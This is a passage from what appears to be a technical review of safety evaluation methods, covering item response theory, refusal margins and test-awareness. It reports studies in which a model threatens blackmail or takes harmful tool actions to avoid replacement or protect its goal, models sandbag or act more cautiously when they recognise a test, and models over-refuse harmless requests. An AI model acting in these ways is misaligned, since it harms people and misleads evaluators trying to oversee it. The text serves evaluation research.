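Researchers therefore choose a scale by convention. Land and Bikel add a penalty to their fit that pulls the average trait level of their 114 models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so a model with $\theta = 1$ is one standard deviation above the sample average. If next year's sample contains stricter models and the tester refits everything, the same model gets a lower $\theta$ without having changed. Keeping the old item parameters prevents this, but there is still no value of $\theta$ at which a model becomes safe. To judge safety, a tester has to convert $\theta$ back into the chance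 of passing particular items and decide whether that chance is high enough.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They collected one reply per item at temperature zero and scored it as a pass or fail using each benchmark's prescribed method. They then removed items that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067.

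| Benchmark | Items | A pass means | Scored by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 296 | Refusing a harmful request | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | Refusing a harmful request | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | 676 | Refusing a harmful request | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Answering a harmless request | Judge model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
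| TruthfulQA | 817 | Answering truthfully | Similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refusing a harmful request | Matching phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | Handling harm in context | Matching phrases | Contextual harm |

The fit gave each model a trait level on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete scores, the researchers then used factor analysis to find a few underlying variables that could produce the correlations among the eight trait levels. One factor explained 47% of the variance in trait levels across models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These percentages do not cover variation in individual replies.

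Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, so scores on the first two benchmarks correlated negatively with scores on the third (−0.67 to −0.77). *SSP-Bench* found the same pattern, while Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation among their 21 models. The larger sample makes the trade-off more believable, at least for prompts as borderline as those in OR-Bench-Hard. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01).

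There are good reasons to doubt the third factor. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the traits directly to the individual items, two factors were best by one standard criterion, and another test showed a smaller gain from adding the third factor than from adding the second. They consider only the finding of at least two factors robust. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the third factor, are also the only two benchmarks scored by matching phrases, so the factor may partly reflect which models use the expected phrases when they refuse. The factor names are also interpretations, and "truthfulness" oddly includes Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

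Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that safety is mainly one trait. They collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to harmful prompts in ten languages, and in their main data the leading factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. But all their prompts asked for something harmful, so the study could show only that models that refuse one kind of harmful request usually refuse others. It could not separate this tendency from a readiness to refuse harmless requests. The 61 configurations also came from 16 underlying models, most of them run at several temperatures.

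The negative correlation is a problem for anyone who averages safety scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to reproduce the resulting ranking of models from 25 well-chosen items, with a rank correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing raised the score on all three, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to measure because its three component scores are positively correlated, but it measures only how strict a model is.

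### Shorter tests

Once a tester knows each item's difficulty and discrimination, a small number of informative items can stand in for a full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 items for each of the three factors and tried it on models that they had not used to choose the items. They compared the results with those from random tests of the same length:

| Factor | Error in predicted score, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
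|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items did better in every case, but random items were already quite good. The roughly 98% reduction from the full suite is possible largely because the items overlap so much.

Adaptive tests select each item based on the model's answers so far. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks tested.

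*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive selection on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. The best result was on AIR-Bench 2024, where six of 5,694 items gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptively selected ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection needed about 556 items to reach a correlation of 0.90, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. The two studies disagree about HarmBench, perhaps because one measured error in the predicted score and the other measured how well a subset ranked ten held-out models.

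Spagliardi and colleagues also report that trait levels separate models at the top of a saturated benchmark. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their trait levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by nearly five units in trait level.

Most of this wider gap comes from a change of scale rather than the extra resolution that margins are supposed to provide. The log-odds of 0.957 and 0.999 are 3.1 and 6.9, so they already differ by 3.8 without any latent-trait model. Across the six benchmarks, the trait levels and the plain scores ranked models almost identically (correlations of 0.97 to 1.00). The trait level makes the gap look larger without adding evidence about it. A score of 0.999 on this benchmark means one failure in 1,000 items, and the same model could easily have had none or three.

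Both studies used only pass-fail data, so neither shows what margins would add. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that converting graded judgments to pass or fail discards information about severity and uncertainty, and they suggest graded models as future work. But grades from a judge may not help much. Zhang and colleagues had safety ratings from 1 to 5 but went back to pass-fail because most ratings were at the extremes and the graded model ranked the language models the same way. Margins between fixed continuations avoid this problem because they vary even when all the replies get the top rating.

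### Patterns that do not fit

The two-parameter model also predicts which combinations of passes and fails are likely. Under the invented figures above, the lenient model has a 40% chance of passing the plain request and failing the other two items, but only a 1% chance of failing the plain request and passing the other two. A person-fit statistic measures how many standard deviations the log-probability of a model's whole pattern of answers is above or below the value expected at its trait level. A very low value suggests that something other than the trait is affecting the answers. In human exams, cheating or careless answering can produce such a value.

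Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for sandbagging, which usually means deliberately underperforming on a test. Their version was closer to acting more safely than usual, because a system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every HarmBench item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of normal models.

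| When the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% |
| Trigger phrase only | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

Caution on every item is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary behaviour from a stricter model. To detect it, the researchers re-estimated the model's trait level from 40 items and compared it with the earlier value. The comparison flagged 84% of the runs with uniform caution, and the two tests together flagged 94–97% of each type. Using both tests presumably causes more false alarms.

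The study had only about 31 runs of each type, and all of them relied on a prompt. The paper acknowledges that a model trained to behave differently under evaluation might vary its answers more cleverly. The comparison with an earlier trait level also fails if the model was already overcautious when the tester recorded that level. The study didn't record margins, which might make some of these cases easier to detect because caution could raise them even on items the model already passed.

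The same data can reveal unannounced changes to the model behind a service. After two months, one service's scores had changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with an expected 2.0%.

### Fitting probabilities directly

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) fitted a latent-trait model to probabilities instead of passes. Their method, Beta-IRT, keeps the formula $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$ but uses it to predict the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. It assumes that the recorded probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with this prediction as the mean. A precision parameter controls how closely they cluster around the mean. The traits and item parameters are chosen to make the recorded probabilities most likely.

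In a simulation with 100 questions of equal discrimination, Beta-IRT recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two simulated test-takers, while the pass-fail version needed at least 64 for comparable results. Overall, Truong and colleagues estimate that Beta-IRT reduces the number of test-takers needed by a factor of 30 to 60. This could matter a great deal for safety tests, because there are few distinct language models to calibrate questions on and many of them are closely related.

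However, the simulation was favourable to Beta-IRT because each recorded probability differed from the formula's prediction only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true probability is 0.7, a pass-fail answer has a variance of 0.21, 2,100 times that of the simulated probability. Real models have their own strengths and gaps, so their probabilities differ much more from any one-trait formula. Measuring the probabilities more precisely doesn't reduce those differences, so calibration on real data would probably save less.

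Truong and colleagues ran a test on real data with 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) from the *DataDecide* experiments described earlier. They calibrated the items on checkpoints from five of the 25 text collections. For the other 20, they estimated trait levels from just 50 questions per benchmark and predicted which collections would give the best accuracy in models with 1 billion parameters.

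On seven of ten benchmarks, Beta-IRT matched or beat the usual method of extrapolating from small models. It failed to find a useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The researchers attribute this to the questions, which were nearly all equally difficult and therefore did little to distinguish between models. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge, where the method worked well.

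The trait level also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

$$\theta \approx k\log(\text{compute}) + h$$

where $k$ and $h$ are constants for each text collection and benchmark. Substituting this into the two-parameter formula means that every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the predicted log-odds of a correct answer on a given question.

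The ten benchmarks test knowledge, reading and common sense, not safety, and the models had at most 1 billion parameters and no safety training. The trend is therefore evidence about ability and does not show whether refusal margins follow the same pattern. The data were also probabilities of the correct answer, not margins, so Du and colleagues' objection to such scores applies here too.

Many companies don't release probabilities, so evaluators may want to use probabilities for some models and passes for others. Takayama and Shimizu show how to fit both in one latent-trait model, assuming that the expected probability equals the expected pass rate. This assumption can easily fail, because a language model's probability for an answer straight after the question may differ from how often it reaches that answer after reasoning. When they combined two public collections of results on the MMLU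 exam, one with probabilities and one with passes, trait levels shifted systematically between them. Probabilities can also be badly calibrated, and *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge, points out that a trait fitted to them carries over their error.

### When more of a trait is not safer

The two-parameter model assumes that a higher trait level always makes passing more likely. That is reasonable for arithmetic but not for caution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model in which both too little and too much of a trait cause failure. Each item has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and

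$$P(\text{pass}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

The constant $A$ makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. The slope $a$ is steeper for narrow bands, so that the probability is close to a half at either limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

One example is a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The expected values are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the \$10, and a reckless one gambles on the \$500. The band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, a model with a risk aversion of −1 always chooses correctly. The rate falls to 54% for a model at 1 and 4% for a model at 3.

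For refusals, a plainly harmful request sets only a minimum strictness for passing, and a harmless one sets only a maximum. A test with both kinds can use the ordinary latent-trait model by reversing the scores on harmless items, as OR-Bench-Hard effectively does. Some requests set both a minimum and a maximum. For example, someone who asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller may need the safe limit and a warning, so a refusal and an unqualified answer would both be failures. The margin between refusal and full compliance is a poor measure here, because a larger margin isn't better. The tester would need to add the answer with a warning as a third continuation and measure its margin against each of the other two.

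Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve language models on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to give opinions without the necessary knowledge. They used system prompts to push each trait to seven levels from −3 to +3. The estimated trait levels usually followed the instructed levels closely. Most correlations were 0.9 or above, but one model's was only 0.12 on introversion. The study did not test strictness about harmful requests, and its data were again passes and fails.

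Adding the trait ratings to ratings of the abilities each item requires improved predictions only modestly. On six ordinary benchmarks, the AUC for separating passed items from failed ones rose by 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark (p = 0.007) and by 0.0015 when it had (p = 0.38).

A judge model sets each item's limits from written instructions, so this method has the advantage that the limits don't depend on which other models are in the sample. The limits are not very exact, though, and an error of one level is large on a seven-level scale. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 traits and generated items with known limits. A second model, which read the items without seeing those limits, recovered both limits exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

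### A trait or a habit of answering

A latent-trait model may fit the answers well without measuring the trait the test was meant to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models questionnaires and tasks designed to measure human personality and attitudes to risk. Agreeing with some statements indicated more of a trait ("I worry about things"), and agreeing with others indicated less of it ("I keep my cool"). A real trait should shift ratings of the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while a habit of giving high or low ratings shifts both in the same direction.

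Let $F$ be a model's average rating on the first group of statements, $R$ its average on the second, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. The estimates are

$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

If a model averages 4 on each group, on a scale from 1 to 5, its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is +1. A questionnaire containing only the first group would have scored the model as anxious.

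Among 20,993 people, $F$ and $R$ had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits, as they should. Among the language models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. If $\rho$ is the correlation, the share of differences between respondents that comes from bias is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

This gives 81–90% for the language models and 9–16% for people. More capable models were less biased, but the bias did not disappear.

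The answers could still look consistent when nearly all of a questionnaire's items pointed the same way. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96 on these questionnaires, which psychologists would normally consider good. The average correlation between items fell to about zero on balanced questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern when they read the answers from the models' logits, so replacing written answers with log-probabilities does not remove the bias. The study did not test refusals, and some of its items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a language model.

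In a safety test, harmless prompts can serve as the reversed statements. The difference between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts then reflects its sensitivity, and their sum reflects its readiness to refuse. Applying the formula to the correlations in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, with the sign changed so that both benchmarks count refusals, gives a readiness share of about 84–89%. This figure is rough because it assumes that both benchmarks are equally good measures and that the two components are independent. It would mean that most of the differences between models on these benchmarks come from how readily they refuse rather than how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

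Users encounter a model's tendency to refuse whenever it declines a request, so this tendency is not an artefact in the same sense as a bias towards high ratings or the label "A".

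## Whether a margin predicts what the model does

Suppose a tester asks a model to forge a doctor's note and finds that a standard refusal leads a standard compliant reply by 4 nats. If those were the only two replies, the model would comply about 2% of the time. Before concluding that it would forge notes for 2% of the users who ask, the tester has to assume that:

- the two texts stand in for everything the model might write, so that the odds between them match the odds between refusing and complying in any words;
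- the part of the reply that the tester scores settles the rest, so that a model that picks the refusal's label, or starts with "I can't", goes on to refuse;
- the test prompt resembles what the model meets in use, including any documents and tools;
- the model replies at once, without reasoning first;
- the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Researchers have studied forced-choice questions the most, by comparing the label a model gives the highest probability with the answer it writes.

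### Labels and written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave multiple-choice questions to six assistants from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, including 414 opinion questions about public issues. They recorded which label had the highest log-probability as the first token. They then had the model write its answer and used a trained classifier to identify which option the model had chosen. On the opinion questions, the two methods gave different answers 66% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter one.

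Refusals caused much of the disagreement. A model could give "B" the highest probability among the labels and still open its reply by declining to give an opinion. On the moral scenarios subject of the MMLU exam, the smallest Llama 2 refused every question when it wrote its answers, although its label probabilities still produced choices. This is a serious fault in a safety test, because the label probabilities missed the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

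The prompt's format also mattered. When the instructions included a sample answer reading "Answer: C", the label probabilities of the largest Llama 2 favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token choices when the questions were perturbed, except in a model whose two kinds of answer already agreed.

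These models are old, and the mismatch shrank as the Llama 2 models got larger, so it may be less of a problem now. Newer results vary by model. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge government actions that restrict a right. The models rated each action from 1 to 5 and also wrote a paragraph, which a judge model rated on the same scale. Where they could, the researchers read the models' own ratings from the log-probabilities of the digits. The two sets of ratings matched closely for Qwen 2.5 72B but poorly for Llama 3.3 70B in all eight languages.

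Some of this gap probably has nothing to do with log-probabilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared written answers to the same safety items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models scored 19.6 percentage points higher on the open-ended form of a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 4.8 points higher on that of a test of social bias. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so scoring may explain part of the difference. Still, using written labels instead of label probabilities does not remove the gap.

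Other studies have found even weaker links between what models choose or report and what they do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models rate statements about their own habits, then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, it was −0.14, even though the human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for the other four traits. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared label logits, the probabilities of whole answers and generated text as measures of a model's values. According to Samway and colleagues, the measured values correlated only weakly with behaviour in scenarios where those values mattered.

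Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences motivate models. Seven models made forced choices between outcomes, such as which lives to save, and a ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the rest. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if the model's essay, abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51% of the time. Work done after a plain instruction to try hard won 77% of its comparisons, so the models could do better work when prompted to.

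These results are weaker evidence against refusal margins than they may seem, because they concern whether a model's self-description predicts its habits, or whether liking an outcome predicts working harder for it. Predicting behavior from a refusal margin takes a much shorter inference, from the model choosing to refuse a request to the model refusing it.

### From a choice to an action

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested this shorter inference in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harmful actions to make 252 conflicts in which the model could protect its goal only by doing harm. For example, it might have to threaten to reveal someone's affair to avoid being permanently replaced. The model answered with the label of one of two options, doing the harm or losing its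 goal. The researchers averaged the margin over ten versions of each prompt, half of them with the options reversed.

In separate comparisons, the model judged which goals would be worse to lose and which harms would be worse to commit. Adding a goal score and a harm score from these comparisons explained 56% of the variation in margins on conflicts left out of the fit. More important goals moved the margin towards harm, and more severe harms moved it towards refusal.

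To see whether choices led to actions, Jaipersaud and Creager put a label into the conversation as the model's answer. Some labels they sampled from the model, and others they inserted, so that they could observe what followed even a choice that the model would rarely make. They then told the model to act by calling one of two tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined it. If $M$ is the margin in favour of refusal and $\tau$ is the temperature of the choice, the probability of a harmful action is

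$$P(\text{harm}) = q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\sigma\left(-\frac{M}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $q_1$ is the chance of a harmful action after a harmful choice and $q_0$ is the chance of one after a refusal. The estimates were 98.1% and 3.4%. Allowing them to differ between conflicts barely improved the predictions, so these two constants and the margin accounted for nearly everything the researchers could predict. At the temperature in the experiment, 0.7, the formula gives:

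| Margin for refusal (nats) | Chooses harm | Acts harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 93% |
| 0 | 50% | 51% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 3.4% |

Above about 4 nats, a larger margin hardly changes the prediction. Nearly all the remaining harmful actions come from runs in which the model chose to refuse and then did the harm anyway. If this is typical, knowing whether a margin is 6 or 10 nats hardly helps predict what a model will do. However, the 3.4% rate of harm after a refusal is an average over all the conflicts, including those in which the model would have chosen harm and the researchers inserted a refusal. The rate may be lower when the model itself chooses to refuse.

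The experiment was also an easy test for margins, because when the model acted, it could see the choice it had made one turn earlier. Following through on that choice is different from acting on a preference nobody has asked about.

### The same conflict in other settings

Jaipersaud and Creager next rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios and measured the label margins again. They subtract in the opposite order, with positive values favouring harm, and report a shift of about −7.5. With refusal as the positive direction, the fitted line is

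$$M_{\text{scenario}} \approx 7.5 + 1.1\,M_{\text{plain}}$$

Adding 7.5 nats multiplies the odds of refusing by about 1,900, so the plain margins would have been useless for predicting how often the model chose harm in the scenarios. They were better for ranking the conflicts by risk, since the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.69. That is high enough to identify the most worrying group of conflicts, but not to order the conflicts within it.

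The researchers then changed how the model had to respond and how much it had to work out for itself. In the mailbox versions, the model acted over several turns, using tools to read emails and take actions.

| Setting | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Scenario, model picks a label | 37.5% (from probabilities) |
| Scenario, model describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, model makes one tool call | 73.8% |
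| Mailbox, prompt says that the harm is the only way to protect the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, relevant emails open, model must infer what to do | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model must also find the emails | 2.8% |

Having the model respond with a tool call instead of a sentence raised the rate of harm by 26 percentage points, with the same facts in the prompt. In both formats, the model sometimes neither did the harm nor refused, for example by referring the matter to someone else. Excluding those responses, the harmful share was 52% for sentences and 85% for tool calls. The label probabilities understated the risk in both formats, and by far more for tool calls.

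In the last row, the model did the harm in 2.8% of runs, but in 84% it neither did the harm nor refused. About one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. A forced choice has no equivalent of an unresolved run, so no margin between the two labels could have predicted such a low rate. An evaluator who saw only the 2.8% could easily mistake a failure to find the relevant emails for a refusal to do harm.

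All of these figures come from one fairly old model that doesn't reason before it answers. Another model might follow its choices less closely, or become more cautious when it has tools. The experiment shows how a tester could check the inference for a particular model, but testers should not use its numbers for any other model.

### Where in the reply the margin sits

A margin can cover the first token, a whole sentence or any stretch in between, and the choice matters because post-training changes some parts of a reply more than others. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) compares a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with its base model at each of the first 20 or so tokens of replies to harmful requests. It uses the KL divergence, which is the average log-probability advantage that the post-trained model gives to the tokens it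 favours. The divergence fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5, which means that the post-trained model's preferred tokens were typically about six times as probable as in the base model at first and only 1.6 times as probable later.

A first-token margin measures the part of a reply that post-training has affected most. It may be a good guide to how replies usually begin, but it is weak evidence of what the model would write after a different beginning. A whole-sequence margin includes the later tokens, but the probability of each is conditional on the tester's earlier words, which the model may not have written itself.

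A very large first-token margin can also have little bearing on whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models start their answers to maths problems with different tokens. The post-trained Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003, a gap of about 15 nats. Yet its answers were about equally likely to be correct whichever token they started with. In the base model, where the probabilities were much less extreme, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the twentieth. Post-training can evidently create a large margin between openings that lead to equally accurate answers. Opening words presumably matter more for refusals, since "I can't" commits a reply to refusing, whereas the first word of a calculation doesn't commit it to a particular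 answer.

A tester can also follow the margin as the model writes. Park and colleagues did this for 720 replies from four models to harmful requests in misleading contexts. Before each token, they compared the average score of a list of compliant words with that of a list of refusing words. The margin averaged over the first five tokens separated safe replies from harmful ones with an AUC of 0.77, which makes it useful for predicting the outcome but far from conclusive.

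The score before the first token was often misleading. In 40% of the safe replies, it favoured compliance at that point but refusal on average over the reply. In another 50%, it favoured compliance both before the first token and on average. Zero was clearly the wrong dividing line for this score, perhaps because some of the listed words are common in all kinds of replies. A tester who wants to treat positive margins as passes should first check against written replies that behaviour changes at zero.

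### Models that reason first

If a model reasons before it answers, as many current models do, its margin differs from one chain of reasoning to the next. For a choice between two options, the probability of an unsafe answer is

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,\sigma\big(-M(x,r)\big)$$

where $r$ is a chain of reasoning and $M(x,r)$ is the margin after it. The tester has to convert each margin to a probability before averaging.

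Suppose 90% of chains end with a margin of +8 nats and 10% end with −8. The mean margin is +6.4, which would correspond to an unsafe answer 0.2% of the time. But the model almost always answers unsafely after the chains that end at −8, so it gives an unsafe answer about 10% of the time. That rate corresponds to a margin of only +2.2 nats. Jaipersaud and Creager point out that averaging margins over different wordings of a prompt carries the same risk.

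Reading the margin before the reasoning starts would avoid the averaging but measure something else. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, as it moved through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose one of four directions, and recorded the probabilities. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction it eventually took had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. By the final quarter, the average was 0.92. The most probable direction changed six times on average before it settled.

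At the last point tested, the forced choice matched the model's actual move in all 1,276 decisions. A margin read after the reasoning can therefore predict the model's move very well, at least for a small model in a maze. In the median case, the preference settled about halfway through the reasoning, but a tester reading along could not have known then that it was final.

Log-probabilities are therefore less useful for reasoning models. If the answer is nearly certain by the end of each chain, its probability adds little information to the answer itself. Most of the randomness is in the chains, which the tester has to sample anyway. In the example, 20 sampled chains would all end at +8 about 12% of the time, and measuring their final margins more precisely would not reveal the tenth of chains that end differently. Margins are more useful when the answer is still uncertain at the end of a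 chain. If every chain ended at +2, the tester could calculate from a single chain that the model answers unsafely 12% of the time.

### Who can read the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model locally can read all of its logits. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) notes that access to hosted models varies and that some providers return only the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. This short list is enough for a forced choice if it includes both labels. If it includes the safe label but not the other, the tester learns only a lower bound on the margin. Park and colleagues' method needs the scores of many specific words, so a short list is not enough for it.

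According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, as of late 2026 developers can request log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort is set to "none".

| Model | Can reasoning be turned off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

So outsiders can't compute margins for OpenAI's most capable public model. For the models in the second row, they can do so only with reasoning off, and the models may behave differently in that mode than in the one most users get. Even permitted requests have sometimes failed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested earlier models with reasoning off. They could get the log-probability of the chosen token, but several models returned errors when users requested two or more alternatives.

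Researchers often have to work around such limits. Only seven of Contreras's 25 models supplied log-probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level maths questions, scored open-weight models by log-probability and closed ones by their written answers. Samway and colleagues' results suggest that this can make comparisons between two models unfair. These limits apply to the public services, but a developer can compute any log-probability for its own models and could agree to give an outside evaluator the same access.

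Repeated sampling is the obvious substitute when log-probabilities are unavailable. Contreras asked every question 30 times, and for the seven models with log-probabilities, the average answer correlated almost perfectly with the score calculated from them (r = 0.999). Samway and colleagues used ten samples where log-probabilities were missing. Sampling has another advantage for reasoning models: each sample has its own reasoning chain, so the share of unsafe answers automatically averages the probability of an unsafe answer across chains.

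Measuring large margins by sampling takes many samples. With 30 samples, the largest finite margin a tester can record is 29 to 1, or 3.4 nats. That is enough to distinguish the invented assistants A and B, whose typical margins are 6 and 2 nats, because 30 samples on a typical request would contain about four unsafe answers from B and usually none from A. But a third version with a margin of 10 nats would look the same as A, and separating those two would take thousands of samples per request. The difference matters only if such large margins predict anything, and the 3.4% of harmful actions that followed refusals in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment is a reason to doubt that they do.

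### If the model recognises the test

A model may refuse more readily when a prompt resembles a test than it would in ordinary use. Margins have the same problem because they come from the same computation as the replies, so anything in the prompt that makes a refusal more probable also raises the margin. Forced-choice prompts may be especially easy to recognise as tests, because few users give an assistant two labelled replies and ask for a single letter.

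If recognizing a test added the same number of nats to the model's margin on every item, the tester would still find the riskiest requests but would underestimate how often the model complies with them. If it raised the margins only on obviously harmful requests, the tester would also rank the requests incorrectly. Context shifted the margin by 7.5 nats in Jaipersaud and Creager's scenarios, but they did not check whether the model recognized the scenarios as tests. It may simply have given the harm more weight once the story contained people.

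Reasoning models could recognise a test in some chains and not in others. Suppose this caused the split in the earlier example, and the model noticed the test in the 90% of chains that ended at +8. The correctly averaged result would still be 10% unsafe answers, but in real use, with no test to notice, nearly all the answers would be unsafe.

To measure the effect of recognizing a test, a tester could compute margins for the same requests with and without signs of a test, such as labelled options or an obviously invented company, while keeping the instructions the same. Including harmless requests would show whether the model had become more cautious overall. The prompt that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used could not isolate the effect of recognition, because it also included an instruction to be cautious.

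## Whether margins warn earlier

A margin could warn of trouble earlier than a pass rate because it can fall while the model still passes every item. A fair test would compute both indicators on the same items for successive versions of one model. The tester would define trouble in advance, such as unsafe replies to 5% of harmful requests, and set an alarm level for each indicator so that both give false alarms equally often. Otherwise, an indicator that raised an alarm at every version would always rank first. The better indicator is the one whose alarm comes longer before the model reaches the 5% threshold.

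Suppose a developer keeps training version A, the invented assistant with a mean margin of 6 nats and a pass rate of 99%. The mean margin falls by 0.13 nats (0.05 standard deviations) at each checkpoint, while the margins stay normally distributed with the same spread. At every checkpoint, the tester compares 500 results with 500 from the original, with the alarm level for each measure set so that an unchanged model would trigger it 1% of the time. On average, the mean margin would reach its alarm level at the third checkpoint and the pass rate at the eighth. The failure rate would reach 5% at the fourteenth, 11 checkpoints after the margin alarm and six after the pass-rate alarm.

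However, the 1% covers only false alarms due to chance. A new stock phrase for refusals, for example, can lower the margins without making the model less safe. If such changes often moved the mean margin by half a standard deviation, the tester would have to set the alarm level beyond that point, and version A would need more than ten checkpoints to reach it. The pass rate would then warn first. Whether margins warn earlier therefore depends heavily on how much they move for reasons unrelated to safety.

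A short literature search found no published safety study that tests whether margins give earlier warning than pass rates. The closest evidence comes from work on forecasting rare failures, predicting what a model will learn in training, and detecting unannounced changes to hosted models.

### How little zero failures prove

If a model shows an unwanted behaviour in 1 of every 10,000 replies, a test with 300 replies will miss it 97% of the time, because

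$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{300} = 0.97$$

If a model shows a behaviour in 1 of every 10,000 replies, a service that sends a million replies a day would show it about 100 times daily. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ independent replies can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 300 replies that limit is 1%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies without a failure.

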